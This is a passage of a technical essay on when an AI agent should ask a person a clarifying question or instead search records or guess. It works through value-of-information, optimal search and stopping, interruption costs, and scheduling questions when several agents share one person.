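Suppose the agent with the quarterly figures has two more doubts. It doesn't know which of the company's eight offices the person works in, and all eight are equally likely, but the report would be the same for any of them. It is also 99% sure that the report will stay inside the company. If that is wrong, the customers' names in the report will reach outside investors, at a loss of 5,000. Leaving the names out would prevent this, but if the report does stay inside, colleagues will need a new version, at a loss of 100. Without asking, the agent should keep the names, because the expected loss is 0.01 × 5,000 = 50, compared with 0.99 × 100 = 99 for leaving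 them out. An answer would reduce the expected loss from 50 to zero.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Entropy is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Ranking the agent's three doubts by entropy reverses their ranking by value.

| What the agent doesn't know | Entropy (bits) | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
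| Which of eight offices the person works in | 3.00 | 0 |
| Fiscal or calendar quarters | 0.88 | 30 |
| Whether the report will leave the company | 0.08 | 50 |

If each question costs 10, the agent should ask about the readers and the quarters but never about the office. *Revelation Control* (2026) states more generally that more detailed information has positive value exactly when no policy based on the less detailed information would already be optimal. But *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, which deals with questions about people's preferences, points out that an agent can safely ignore relevant information if obtaining it costs more than it improves the decision.

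Many systems nevertheless choose their questions by entropy. *CLAIM* (2026) describes one that generates several candidate questions and simulates the user's answer to each. Several language models then respond to the original request with each simulated answer added, and the system picks the question that makes their responses vary least in meaning. This selection rule doesn't account for how much a wrong response would harm the user.

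Tuisov (2026) proves in *Search as Computation Allocation* that the expected fall in entropy equals the value of the next piece of information if the agent's final job is to state probabilities and its loss is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the truth. For other losses, the choice with the largest expected fall in entropy can capture an arbitrarily small share of the available value. Tuisov also proves that if losses can't exceed some maximum, evidence that carries very little information about what matters can't be worth very much. This fits the doubt about the readers, where an answer that removes 0.08 bits is worth 50 only because the loss can reach 5,000.

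How often the difference matters depends on the task. *Beyond Information Seeking* (2026) compares two ways of choosing the next question for a patient: by entropy, and by how much the question reduces a risk score that accounts for severity. Over 2,000 partly known patient states, the two criteria directly conflicted in 11.4%. On average, the questions chosen by entropy still achieved about 90% of the reduction in risk. Entropy seems a decent substitute in diagnosis, where most of what the doctor doesn't know is relevant to the treatment. It may be a worse one for an agent with an open-ended office task, because the agent can be unsure about many things that don't matter.

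Entropy also leaves out what happens if the agent acts without asking. Suppose the person would notice the wrong quarters at once, and fixing them would cost 25. Guessing then has an expected loss of 7.5, which is less than the cost of asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by treating a correction as information that the agent gets by acting. Under its method, asking first often adds no value when corrections cost little.

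### Looking one step ahead

The value of 10 for an old report assumed that nobody was available to ask. If the agent can ask, it never has to accept a loss of more than 10, and the report has much less left to save. Suppose that the agent reads one report and then has to act or ask. It will act if the report shows fiscal quarters and ask if it shows calendar quarters, so its expected cost is

$$2 + 0.62 \times 9.68 + 0.38 \times 10 = 11.80.$$

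The report is now worth 0.20, a tenth of its cost. An agent following a one-step rule gathers information only if the next piece is worth at least what it costs, so it will ask at once, at a cost of 10. But the full plan, which allows for further reports, starts by reading one and costs 9.81. Even allowing for just a second report, whenever the first shows fiscal quarters, lowers the cost to 9.84, which makes reading first better than asking at once.

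One-step rules tend to stop too early because, as Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) explain in *Selecting Computations*, it often takes more than one result to change a decision. For example, an agent that starts from even odds, with nobody to ask, is 80% sure after one report. A second report that agrees won't change its choice, and one that disagrees will only bring it back to even odds, where switching gains nothing. The second report therefore has no value on its own, so the one-step rule stops after the first, at a total cost of 22. But two more reports together would be worth 9.6 and cost 4. Both disagree with the first 16% of the time, and switching then cuts the expected loss from 80 to 20. Reading reports until one side leads by three has a total cost of 11.23, about half that of the one-step rule.

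The rule never errs in the other direction. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever it continues, the best policy continues too. They also prove that the best policy's average number of observations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one observation. An agent that can ask for 10 has at most 10 to save, so at 2 per report it should read no more than five on average. (The actual figure is 1.93.)

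A single run can last longer than that. Each time a calendar report follows a fiscal one, the agent is back at 0.70, where opening another report is again the best move. After three such pairs it has spent 12, more than the question would have cost, but it should still open another report because it can't recover the 12. This happens about 0.4% of the time.

Designers have known about the problem for decades and mostly accept it. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, give the main reason, which is that the number of possible sequences of tests grows exponentially with the number of tests. They worked on Pathfinder, a program that helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases. They partly solve the problem by ranking the tests by their individual net values and checking whether the first two, three or more are worth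 running as a batch, even if no single test is worth running alone. This would help the agent that started from even odds, but not the agent that can ask, because no fixed batch of reports brings that agent's cost below 10. A batch of two, for example, costs 10.60. The full plan does better only because it can skip the second report and ask as soon as the first one shows calendar quarters.

Some evidence also suggests that looking one step ahead is good enough. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease, in which one-step analysis did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), show that the one-step assumption is "untenable in general", but their Othello program, which relied on it, soundly beat a standard search program that used the same evaluation of positions,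 and examined far fewer positions. Neither result concerns questions to people, but the running example is somewhat reassuring about those, because an agent that stops too soon and asks loses only 0.19, while one that stops too soon and guesses can lose much more.

### Thinking as an action

In Othello, the information comes from the program's own calculations. Russell and Wefald made this the basis of a general theory, rational metareasoning, which they set out in 1991. It treats each computation as an action that takes time and may improve the eventual decision. Their value of a computation is the improvement the agent can expect from performing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computation involved. In the notation used here, an agent with belief $b$ assigns computation $c$ the value

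$$\text{VOC}(c) = R(b) - \big(\text{cost}(c) + E[V(b')]\big),$$

where $R(b)$ is the expected loss from stopping now and $V(b')$ is the lowest expected cost from the belief $b'$ that the computation leaves behind. The agent should stop thinking when no computation has a positive value. The same formula covers searches. If stopping includes the option to ask, opening the first old report has a value of 10 − 9.81 = 0.19.

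Skyrms shows that Good's theorem also applies to thinking, even if no outside evidence arrives, provided that the agent regards the coming change in its beliefs as genuine learning. Thinking that takes no time or resources can't hurt such an agent on average, but it may well be worth nothing, like the hundred answers about the quarters. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that language models asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased, although longer reasoning gave them no new information about the user.

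If thinking reduces the value of the outcome, so does thinking about whether to ask. The full plan for the quarterly figures is worth 0.19 more than asking at once, so an agent that loses more than 0.19 by solving the equations would have done better to ask without solving them. But it can't know this without estimating how much the solution would help, and that estimate takes thought too, and so on. Deciding how much to think is also often harder than the original decision. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) makes this objection to any agent that tries to find the best deliberation for each decision.

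Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), show how hard it can be to choose which tests to run. In their example, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper and has time for two of three tests. It should test for silver first. If there is silver, it should test for gold next, because copper is worth less than silver and a test for it would be useless. If there is no silver, it should test for copper. This case is easy, but with many options the problem is NP-hard, even if each option allows only one simple test, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Choosing tests to find out which of several states the world is in can be harder still.

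The simplest response to the regress is to use a quick estimate instead of looking for the best one. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) notes that most recent studies either do this or keep to small problems. The value of perfect information is a good first check because it takes one multiplication to calculate and no other information can be worth more. If a guess about the quarters had an expected loss below 2, neither a report nor a question could be worth getting, and the agent could act without further thought.

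Another reply is to do the thinking in advance. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (1989), by Eric Horvitz and colleagues, recommends analysing typical problems offline, weighted by their expected frequency. The ranges for acting, searching and asking are a small example. Once they are worked out, the agent only has to compare its probability with four fixed limits. A saving of 0.19 hardly justifies solving the equations for one report, but over 10,000 similar requests it comes to 1,900. *Learning to select computations* (2017) has the system learn such a policy from experience, so nobody has to solve the equations.

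Russell and Subramanian generalise this reply. They argue that optimality should be demanded of the whole program rather than of each decision. An agent is "bounded optimal" if its program does at least as well as any other that could run on the same machine in the same environment. They compare this to the step in moral philosophy from judging acts to judging rules. This ends the regress for the agent, which doesn't have to justify each deliberation because its designer has already compared the programs. But the designer still has to describe the environment correctly. In the running example, overrating the old reports by one percentage point makes the agent read when it should ask.

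## How many failed searches justify a question

Every old report in the running example shows one convention or the other, though sometimes the wrong one. Many other searches find nothing. Suppose the agent searches a shared drive for a note on which quarters the person uses. If it finds nothing, fiscal quarters are still 70% likely, but the drive is now less likely to contain a note. Another search is therefore worth less than the last one, and at some point the agent should stop searching and ask.

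### Weitzman's boxes

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves this kind of problem for a searcher with several places to look. Each place is a closed box with a prize of unknown size, independent of the other prizes. Opening box $i$ costs $c_i$ and reveals its prize $x_i$. The searcher can open the boxes in any order, stop at any time, and keep the largest prize found.

Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, which is the sure reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box. If delays don't matter, this is the number $z_i$ that solves

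$$c_i = E[\max(x_i - z_i,\,0)].$$

The searcher should open the box with the highest reservation price next, and stop once the best prize so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. Each reservation price depends only on its own box, so the searcher doesn't have to compare all the possible orders.

It can be best to start with the option that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either or both of two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Alpha is also quicker to develop, and on its own it is worth 55.5, compared with 19.7 for omega. But starting with omega is worth 56.3 in total and starting with alpha is worth 55.9, so the company should develop omega first. An option is worth trying early because it may end the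 search, so only its large payoffs affect its place in the order.

A missing fact is an all-or-nothing prize. If finding it is worth $R$ and place $i$ contains it with probability $p_i$, the equation becomes $c_i = p_i(R - z_i)$, so

$$z_i = R - \frac{c_i}{p_i}.$$

The agent should start where the cost divided by the chance of success, $c_i/p_i$, is lowest. Asking is a box that always contains the prize, so its reservation price is the prize's value, $R$, minus the cost of the question. Since an answer ends the search, the agent should never look anywhere $c_i/p_i$ is higher than the cost of asking.

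For the quarterly figures, asking costs 10. Suppose a style guide costs 2 to read and specifies the convention with probability 0.5, and a mail archive costs 3 to search and contains it with probability 0.25. The ratio of cost to probability is 4 for the guide and 12 for the archive. Only the guide's ratio is below the cost of asking, so the agent should read the guide and, if that fails, ask without searching the archive. This costs 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 on average. Searching the archive before asking would raise the average to 7.25.

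The survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) describes a later argument that helps explain why the rule works. If each prize were capped at its box's reservation price, and the searcher could see all the capped prizes for free, the searcher would take the largest one. No policy in the original problem can do better than this on average. With $R$ = 100, the guide's capped prize is 96 half the time and 0 otherwise, and asking always gives 90. The larger of the two is 93 on average, which is 100 minus the cost of 7.

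Weitzman's searcher has to open a box before taking its prize, but a purchasing agent can act on a guess by ordering from a supplier without checking the price. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) explains that simple rankings are then no longer optimal, because the right order for two boxes can depend on what is in a third. Two simple policies are to follow Weitzman's rule or to take the box with the highest average prize without opening it. The better of the two still achieves at least half of the best possible payoff.

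The independence assumption is also doubtful for records. If the style guide doesn't mention the convention, perhaps nobody wrote it down, which makes the archive less likely to contain it. Weitzman warns that the rule "does not readily generalize" and that with dependent prizes the best strategy can become very complicated.

### Searching the same place again

Opening one of Weitzman's boxes settles what is in it. One search of a shared drive doesn't, because the note may be there under an unexpected name. Wang and colleagues model this with two probabilities. The answer is in the records with probability $p$, and if it is there, each search finds it with probability $\alpha$. (In this section, $p$ no longer stands for the probability of fiscal quarters, $\alpha$ is not an error rate, and $k$ counts failed searches instead of giving the cost of a question.)

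If the answer is in the records, $k$ searches in a row all fail with probability $(1-\alpha)^k$. If it isn't, they are certain to fail. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{in the records} \mid k \text{ failures}) = \frac{p(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

The next search succeeds if the answer is there and the search finds it, so its chance of success is

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

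Each failed search multiplies the odds that the answer is in the records by $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the chance that a search finds an answer that is there. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, each failure halves the odds. The table starts from a probability of $p$ = 0.6 that the records contain the answer.

| Failed searches $k$ | Probability that the answer is in the records | Chance $q(k)$ that the next search succeeds |
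|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.429 | 0.214 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.158 | 0.079 |
| 4 | 0.086 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.022 |
| 6 | 0.023 | 0.011 |

Suppose these numbers describe the shared drive, and each search of it costs 2. Another search is worthwhile only if $q(k)$ exceeds 0.2, because a successful search saves the 10 that a question costs. The agent should therefore ask after two failed searches. This costs 8.90 on average, compared with 10 for asking at once, 9.00 for asking after one failed search and 9.25 for asking after three.

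Unlike with the old reports, the agent only needs to look one search ahead here, because the chance of success only falls. If one search isn't worth its cost, no later one will be. This is no longer true when there are several places to search. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* (Ross, 1968) considers an object hidden in one of several places, where any search may overlook it. If the object is worth the same wherever it turns up, the searcher should either look where the chance of success per unit of cost is highest or stop. But it can be hard to tell when to stop. In one of Ross's examples, there are two places, each search costs 50, and the object is worth 100. No plan of one or two searches is worth its cost, but a plan of three gains about 2 on average.

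Ross also shows that a penalty for giving up has the same effect on the best strategy as a reward for finding the object. The burden of asking can therefore serve as the penalty. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* (Chew, 1973) adds an "unsearchable" location, which for an agent could represent information that only the person has. If the penalty satisfies a certain condition, Chew's searcher can find the best time to stop by looking as many steps ahead as there are places to search.

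### Searching while the question waits

So far, asking has ended the search, but people often take a while to answer, and the agent can keep searching while it waits. Wang and colleagues divide time into periods, and the person is free to answer in each one with probability $a$. The agent can search once per period, whether or not it has asked. If it finds the answer before the person gets to the question, it withdraws the question.

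The four costs are $w$ for each period in which the task is unfinished, $c$ for each search, $\kappa$ for the interruption when the agent sends a question, and $\eta$ for the person's time when they answer it. The last two are separate because a question the agent withdraws still interrupts the person, even though they don't spend time answering it.

Take an agent that has nothing left to do except find the missing fact. Its question is pending and the person is busy. Wang and colleagues prove that it should search again exactly when

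$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c.$$

The left side is the expected saving from one more search. With probability $q(k)$, the search succeeds and avoids both the person's cost $\eta$ of answering and the wait for that answer. A person who is free with probability $a$ in each period takes $1/a$ periods on average to respond, and each period of waiting costs $w$. The right side is the cost of the search. The notification cost $\kappa$ doesn't appear because the agent has already incurred it and can't recover it.

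In the paper's example, $w$ and $\eta$ are both 1, $a$ = 0.5 and $c$ = 0.1, and the records are as in the table. A successful search saves 1 + 1/0.5 = 3. After four failures, another search has an expected saving of 0.043 × 3 = 0.129, more than its cost of 0.1. After five, the expected saving falls to 0.022 × 3 = 0.067, so the agent should stop searching and wait for an answer. Searching while the question is pending lowers its expected cost from 3 to 2.48.

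### When to send the question

Before the agent has asked, a successful search also saves the notification cost, but searching first delays the question. At the start of the example, delaying the question by one search costs 0.48 on average, and the search has a 0.3 chance of making the question unnecessary. Searching first is therefore worthwhile only if the notification cost is more than 0.48/0.3 = 1.60. Repeating this calculation after each failure gives the following limits.

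| Cost of a notification $\kappa$ | Failed searches before the agent asks |
|---|---|
| up to 1.60 | 0 |
| 1.60 to 3.06 | 1 |
| 3.06 to 5.96 | 2 |
| 5.96 to 11.72 | 3 |
| 11.72 to 23.00 | 4 |
| 23.00 to 46.13 | 5 |
| 46.13 to 93.07 | 6 |

The limits roughly double at each step because each failure roughly halves the chance that the next search succeeds.

The agent therefore has two thresholds, one for asking and one for stopping the search while a question is pending, and either can be higher. If a notification carries a penalty of 1, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits, for up to five failures. If the penalty is 60, perhaps because the notification would wake somebody up, the agent should search until it has failed six times, then ask and stop searching. The sixth search wouldn't be worthwhile with a question already pending, but before asking it still has a small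 chance of avoiding the penalty of 60.

### Agents that don't act on failed searches

To apply either threshold, an agent only has to count its failed searches and act on the count. Current agents are bad at this. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool that the researchers could break so that it returned paragraphs on unrelated topics. The agents could answer from memory but had nobody to ask. They called 97–100% of the broken tool's results useless, yet after five such results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions at that point, although it got 114 of them right when the researchers made it answer. Claude Sonnet 5 did somewhat better.

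Putting the five-failure rule in the prompt helped only partly, and three smaller models didn't stop at the limit even when shown a running count. When the program around the model enforced the rule, every model did better with the broken tool. Wang and colleagues' example also uses a limit of five, but the match is a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues chose their limit using practice questions, in a set-up where a broken tool either recovered within three failures or never did, and they expect other sources to need a different limit.

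Searching can also make a model less likely to decline a question it can't answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 with and without search. With search, the models correctly answered 68.8% of answerable questions, up from 55.5%, but they declined to answer only 47.7% of unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%. They did worst on questions with missing context, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the US state. They declined to answer 27.7% of these without search and 22.0% with it. Searching can't determine which Georgia the user meant, so the right response is to ask.

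### Other work can be a reason to ask sooner

An agent that lacks one fact can often get on with the rest of its task. For example, a purchasing agent that doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time can still work out what each supplier would charge. Wang and colleagues prove that such an agent should sometimes ask its question without delay, even though it has other work it could do first.

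Their example compares two agents that are identical except that one has one period of other work left and the other has none. A single search shows for certain whether the records contain the answer ($\alpha$ = 1), and there is an even chance that they do ($p$ = 0.5). Delay, a notification and an answer each carry a penalty of 1, a search carries a penalty of 0.1, and the person is free half the time.

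| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once, search if the person is busy |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If the agent searches first, the extra work adds an average of 0.50 periods. Half the time the search succeeds, and the agent then needs another period for the work. If the search fails, the agent can do the work while it waits for the person, so the work adds no time. If the agent asks at once, the extra work adds an average of only 0.25 periods. When the person is free, the agent works while the person answers. The work takes an additional period only if the person is busy and the search succeeds, which happens a quarter of the time.

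The agent with nothing else to do should therefore search first, and the agent with work left should ask at once. The chance that the person has to answer rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The two agents should act differently only when $p$ is between 0.42 and 0.525. Below that range both should ask first, and above it both should search first.

That range is narrow, but it comes from a case with only one useful search. When Wang and colleagues let the agent search repeatedly, adding a unit of work raised the expected number of answers under the best policy in at least 88% of the settings they tried. A failed search is a greater loss when the agent could have spent the time on work that has to be done anyway, so the agent should stop searching sooner.

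### Withdrawing a question

Asking at once is attractive in this example partly because the agent can keep searching and withdraw its question. Some systems don't allow this, and an agent that has asked must wait for the answer, though it can do other work. There, the agent with one period of work should search first, which would cost 3.60, compared with 4.00 for asking at once. The person would then answer half the time.

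If the agent can withdraw its question, it should ask at once, which brings the total cost to 3.55, a saving of 0.05. It then always sends a question, instead of half the time, and withdraws a quarter of its questions, so the person answers 75% of the time, up from 50%. Finishing the task sooner lowers the total by 0.75 and running fewer searches lowers it by 0.05, but extra notifications add 0.50 and extra answers add 0.25. Withdrawal therefore reduces the total cost but takes up more of the person's time.

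The saving is small and depends on the cost of a notification. If that cost were above 1.1 instead of 1, the agent should search first even with the option to withdraw. Withdrawal was more valuable across a wider range of settings with repeated searches, where it lowered the cost of the best policy in every setting, by 1.9% to 6.6% on average. In 19% to 40% of settings, it also increased the number of answers.

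### A low question rate proves little

Wang and colleagues advise against judging an agent by how rarely it asks, since both other work and the option to withdraw can make the best agent ask more often. An agent can also ask less often by wasting effort. In the shared drive, an agent that searches up to twice before asking needs to ask 55% of the time and has an expected cost of 8.90. An agent that asks only after ten failed searches needs to ask 40% of the time, but its expected cost is 14.40, which is more than if it had asked at once every time.

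How often an agent should ask also depends on how likely it is that somebody wrote the answer down. An agent that works with well-kept records should ask less often than one whose user keeps everything in their head, even if both follow the same rule. A fair comparison has to use the same tasks and count searches, delays and the person's time together.

### What the model takes for granted

Wang and colleagues assume that the agent knows $p$, $\alpha$ and $a$, but in practice somebody has to estimate them. The number of searches worth making while a question is pending isn't very sensitive to $p$. In the example with $p$ = 0.6, the agent stops after five failures. It would stop after three with $p$ = 0.3 and after seven with $p$ = 0.9, because each failure halves the odds that the answer is there. The quality of the search can matter more. If each search finds an existing answer only 20%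 of the time, a failure is weak evidence that the answer isn't there, so the agent should make up to ten attempts.

This also assumes that each search has a fresh chance of success. An agent that repeats the same query in an unchanged drive will fail for the same reason, even if the note is there. It should count these identical searches as one failed search, then change the query or ask.

In the model, the agent never acts on a guess. That is reasonable for the quarterly figures, but if the report is only a rough draft, guessing has an expected loss of 6, so the agent should guess rather than search the drive or ask.

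Finally, every answer and every successful search in the model is correct, and the agent can tell when a search has succeeded. Wang and colleagues checked whether purchasing agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol could tell. Each search returned six documents, including decoys such as a superseded requirement and a supplier's own recommendation. The agents recognised all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 sets of documents that lacked the binding requirement. They note that this result follows from how they designed the documents and doesn't test the assumption in general. Company records may not mark which version is current, and an agent that mistakes an old note for the answer will stop searching, withdraw its question and use the wrong quarters.

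## What a question costs the person who answers

In the running example, a question has so far cost a flat 10. That figure combines three costs that were separate in the search model: the interruption, the person's time and the delay. The interruption includes the effort of turning from other work to the question and then finding one's place again.

Suppose the interruption, including the switch of attention, accounts for 4 of the 10 and the answer for 2. The other 4 is delay. Each period of waiting costs 2, and the person is free to answer in half of the periods, so the wait lasts two periods on average. If the person is free with probability $a$ instead, the question costs

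$$4 + 2 + \frac{2}{a}.$$

The right choice is sensitive to $a$. An agent that is 70% sure that fiscal quarters are meant should ask at once if the person is free in more than about 55% of periods. Between 44% and 55%, it should read old reports first, and below 44% it should rely on the reports and never ask. These thresholds assume that the agent doesn't read while it waits. If other work fills the whole wait, the delay adds no cost, so the total cost of the question is 6 and the agent should ask at once.

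Several questions can share one switch of attention. If each switch counts as 4 and each answer as 2, five questions asked in separate interruptions add up to 30, before counting any waiting. Answering all five in one sitting adds up to 4 + 5 × 2 = 14. Holding a question for the next sitting avoids a switch but adds 2 for each extra period of delay, so it is worthwhile only if the delay is shorter than two periods.

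### Doing nothing as an option

The agent with the quarterly figures has to choose some convention, but an agent considering whether to offer help that nobody requested can also do nothing. In that case, the cost-benefit reasoning that Horvitz recommended leads to two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and another between asking and acting.

Suppose the agent could add a comparison with last year to the report, and let $p$ be the probability that the person wants one. Leaving out a comparison they want costs $M$ = 40, because somebody has to add it later. Including one they don't want costs $U$ = 25, because somebody has to check it and cut it. Asking costs $k$ = 10 either way. The expected losses are

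$$\text{do nothing: } Mp, \qquad \text{ask: } k, \qquad \text{act: } U(1-p).$$

The agent should do nothing if $p$ is below $k/M$ = 0.25, act if $p$ is above $1 - k/U$ = 0.6, and ask if $p$ is in between. The thresholds aren't symmetric around 0.5 because the two mistakes aren't equally bad.

As the cost of an interruption rises, the two thresholds move closer together, and at a cost of about 15.4 they meet, leaving no range in which the agent should ask. If the person is about to give a presentation and a question would cost 20, the agent should add the comparison without asking if $p$ is above 0.385 and otherwise leave it out.

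### When the person doesn't reply

A handover can also fail because nobody responds to it. In Scerri and colleagues' model, an agent can revise a transfer of control, and a small example shows why it might take a decision back.

Suppose there are no old reports, and the agent has sent its question about the quarters. There is a 90% chance that the person is at work and free to answer in half of the periods, and a 10% chance that they are away and won't answer in time. Guessing has an expected loss of 30 and an answer takes 2 units of the person's time, so a reply has a net benefit of 28. Waiting another period adds a loss of 2, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a reply in that period is above 2/28, or about 7%.

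The chance of a reply in the next period starts at 45%. Each silent period halves the odds that the person is there, just as a failed search lowers the odds that a note exists. The chance of a reply falls to 11% after five silent periods and 6% after six, at which point the agent should stop waiting and guess. This plan has an average loss of 13.9, including the interruption, which is still much lower than the loss from guessing immediately.

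If the agent knew that the person was at work, it would learn nothing from their silence. If waiting was right at the start, it would then still be right, however long the agent had waited, unless a deadline made further delay more harmful.

An agent that needs approval for a payment can't take the decision back in this way, because silence doesn't give it permission.

### Attention at Anthropic

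The numbers above are invented, and real ones are scarce. Some of the most detailed come from Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found that by August, the agents working interactively with employees logged six hours for every hour that employees worked, and they describe human attention as the bottleneck for what the agents produce.

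Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that agents in the study spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person's input. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study, gives about the same figure for interactive sessions and says the agents were waiting for instructions, confirmation of results or a next direction. Clarifying questions therefore account for only part of the 80%, perhaps a small part, because it also includes time when agents had finished one job and were waiting for another.

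The figure also doesn't show how much harm the waiting did. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent uses little computing power, so the harm depends on whether somebody needs the result. If a report is due next week, an agent that waits overnight may do no harm.

The study also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein reports 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. A week has only 168 hours, so the engineers can't be reading most of it. A person who hasn't followed the agent's work needs some of it explained before they can answer a question about it, and that adds reading time. "Fiscal or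 calendar quarters?" takes seconds to read, but a question that needs a 500-word summary takes two minutes at the same pace, before the person has begun to think about it.

Employees also had trouble telling which requests were urgent. One engineer compared the agents to a group of children in which the one who wants a juice box opened sounds as alarmed as the one with a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this to an older argument in automation research that a machine needs some model of what the people around it are doing to be a good team member. Without one, an agent can't estimate how disruptive an interruption would be. People also have no good way to choose which agent to answer if they can't tell how much harm a delay would do.

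Managing agents also takes effort that can't be attributed to any single question. According to 华尔街见闻, "meta-work", such as building monitoring tools or arranging for agents to check one another, rose from about 10% of Anthropic employees' interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Hochstein mentions one agent whose job was to triage requests from other agents. Most companies probably don't work this way yet. Anthropic builds these agents and has reorganised its work around them, so its figures are better evidence of where heavy users may be heading than of how much effort a typical question takes today.

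### Several agents and one person

When one person oversees several agents, answering one of them delays the others. Wang and colleagues extend their model of searching and asking to this case by assuming that the person can answer one question in each period when he or she is free.

Take two tasks, A and B, that have no other work left and whose missing facts only the person knows. Each period of delay costs $w_A$ for the first task and $w_B$ for the second. If each had a person to itself, each would wait $1/a$ periods on average. With one person between them, the task that goes second waits another $1/a$ periods. The cheaper task to delay should go second, so sharing the person adds

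$$\frac{\min(w_A, w_B)}{a}$$

to the total cost. Wang and colleagues call this the pairwise price of shared attention. If the person is free half the time and the delay costs are 4 and 1, the price is 1/0.5 = 2.

When several tasks of this kind share one person, the total cost of sharing is the sum of the costs for each pair of tasks, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of tasks. Suppose ten agents each have a question like the one about the quarters, each for a different report. Each pair adds 2/0.5 = 4, and there are 45 pairs, so sharing the person adds 180 in total and raises the average cost of a question from 10 to 28.

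Individual questions vary widely around the average cost. The first question to be answered costs 10, the second 14, the third 18, and the tenth 46. If agents can only ask or guess, and guessing has an expected loss of 30, five of the ten should ask, a sixth could do either, and the other four should guess. But if each agent considers only its own task, it will put the cost of its question at 10, and all ten will ask. If the agents can also read old reports, even the second question isn't worth asking, because it costs 14 and relying on the reports alone has an expected cost of 10.06.

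### No fixed order of priority

Wang and colleagues prove that no urgency score computed from a task's own details can always rank agents' questions correctly. Even if every agent attaches an honest score of this kind to its question, a person who answers the highest score first may answer the questions in the wrong order.

The counterexample has three tasks. The person is available in every period, and a single low-cost search shows whether a task's missing fact is in the records. Each period of delay costs 4 for task A, 1 for task B and 0.5 for task C. The chance that the records contain the fact is 75% for A, 10% for B and zero for C. While the person answers one question, the agents on the other tasks can search. The table gives the expected total cost for each question the person could answer first.

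| Tasks | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | not applicable |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B, the person should answer A first, though the advantage is just 0.035. B's search will probably fail and leave it waiting an extra period, but that wait does little harm. Answering B first would leave A waiting only a quarter of the time, but the wait would do four times as much harm.

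Task C changes this because only the person can answer it. If the person answers A first, B still needs an answer 90% of the time, and C then waits another period behind it, for an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the person answers B first, A still needs an answer only 25% of the time, so the expected loss from C's extra wait is 0.125. The difference of 0.325 is much larger than A's lead of 0.035, so the person should now answer B first.

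A score based only on each task would have to put A above B when C is absent and B above A when C is present, which is impossible because A and B themselves haven't changed. Accurate urgency reports from agents would still help the people at Anthropic, but something that can see all the waiting questions has to choose the order.

### How much coordination saves

Finding the best plan for many tasks takes too long because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore use an approximation based on problems with one or two tasks, which a computer can solve exactly. They estimate a plan's future cost by summing what each task would cost if it had a person to itself, plus the extra cost for each pair of tasks that share the person. In every period, their policy chooses the plan with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future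 cost. If every remaining fact has to come from the person, the policy's cost is at most twice that of the best possible plan.

In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it did far better than that, with an average cost within 0.07% of the optimum. It cost 18% less on average than a rule that always asks and puts the most urgent task first, 31% less than one that asks in random order, and 29% less than one in which each agent works until it gets stuck, searches once and then asks.

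Most of these savings, though, come from weighing searching against asking for each task separately. Wang and colleagues also tested a policy that does this but ignores the effect on other tasks. It was within 1.24% of the optimum on average, and adding the pairwise prices saved only another 1.1%. With a handful of agents, sensible individual choices seem to matter more than coordination. Coordination becomes more important as the number grows, and with 48 tasks the prices saved 12.1%.

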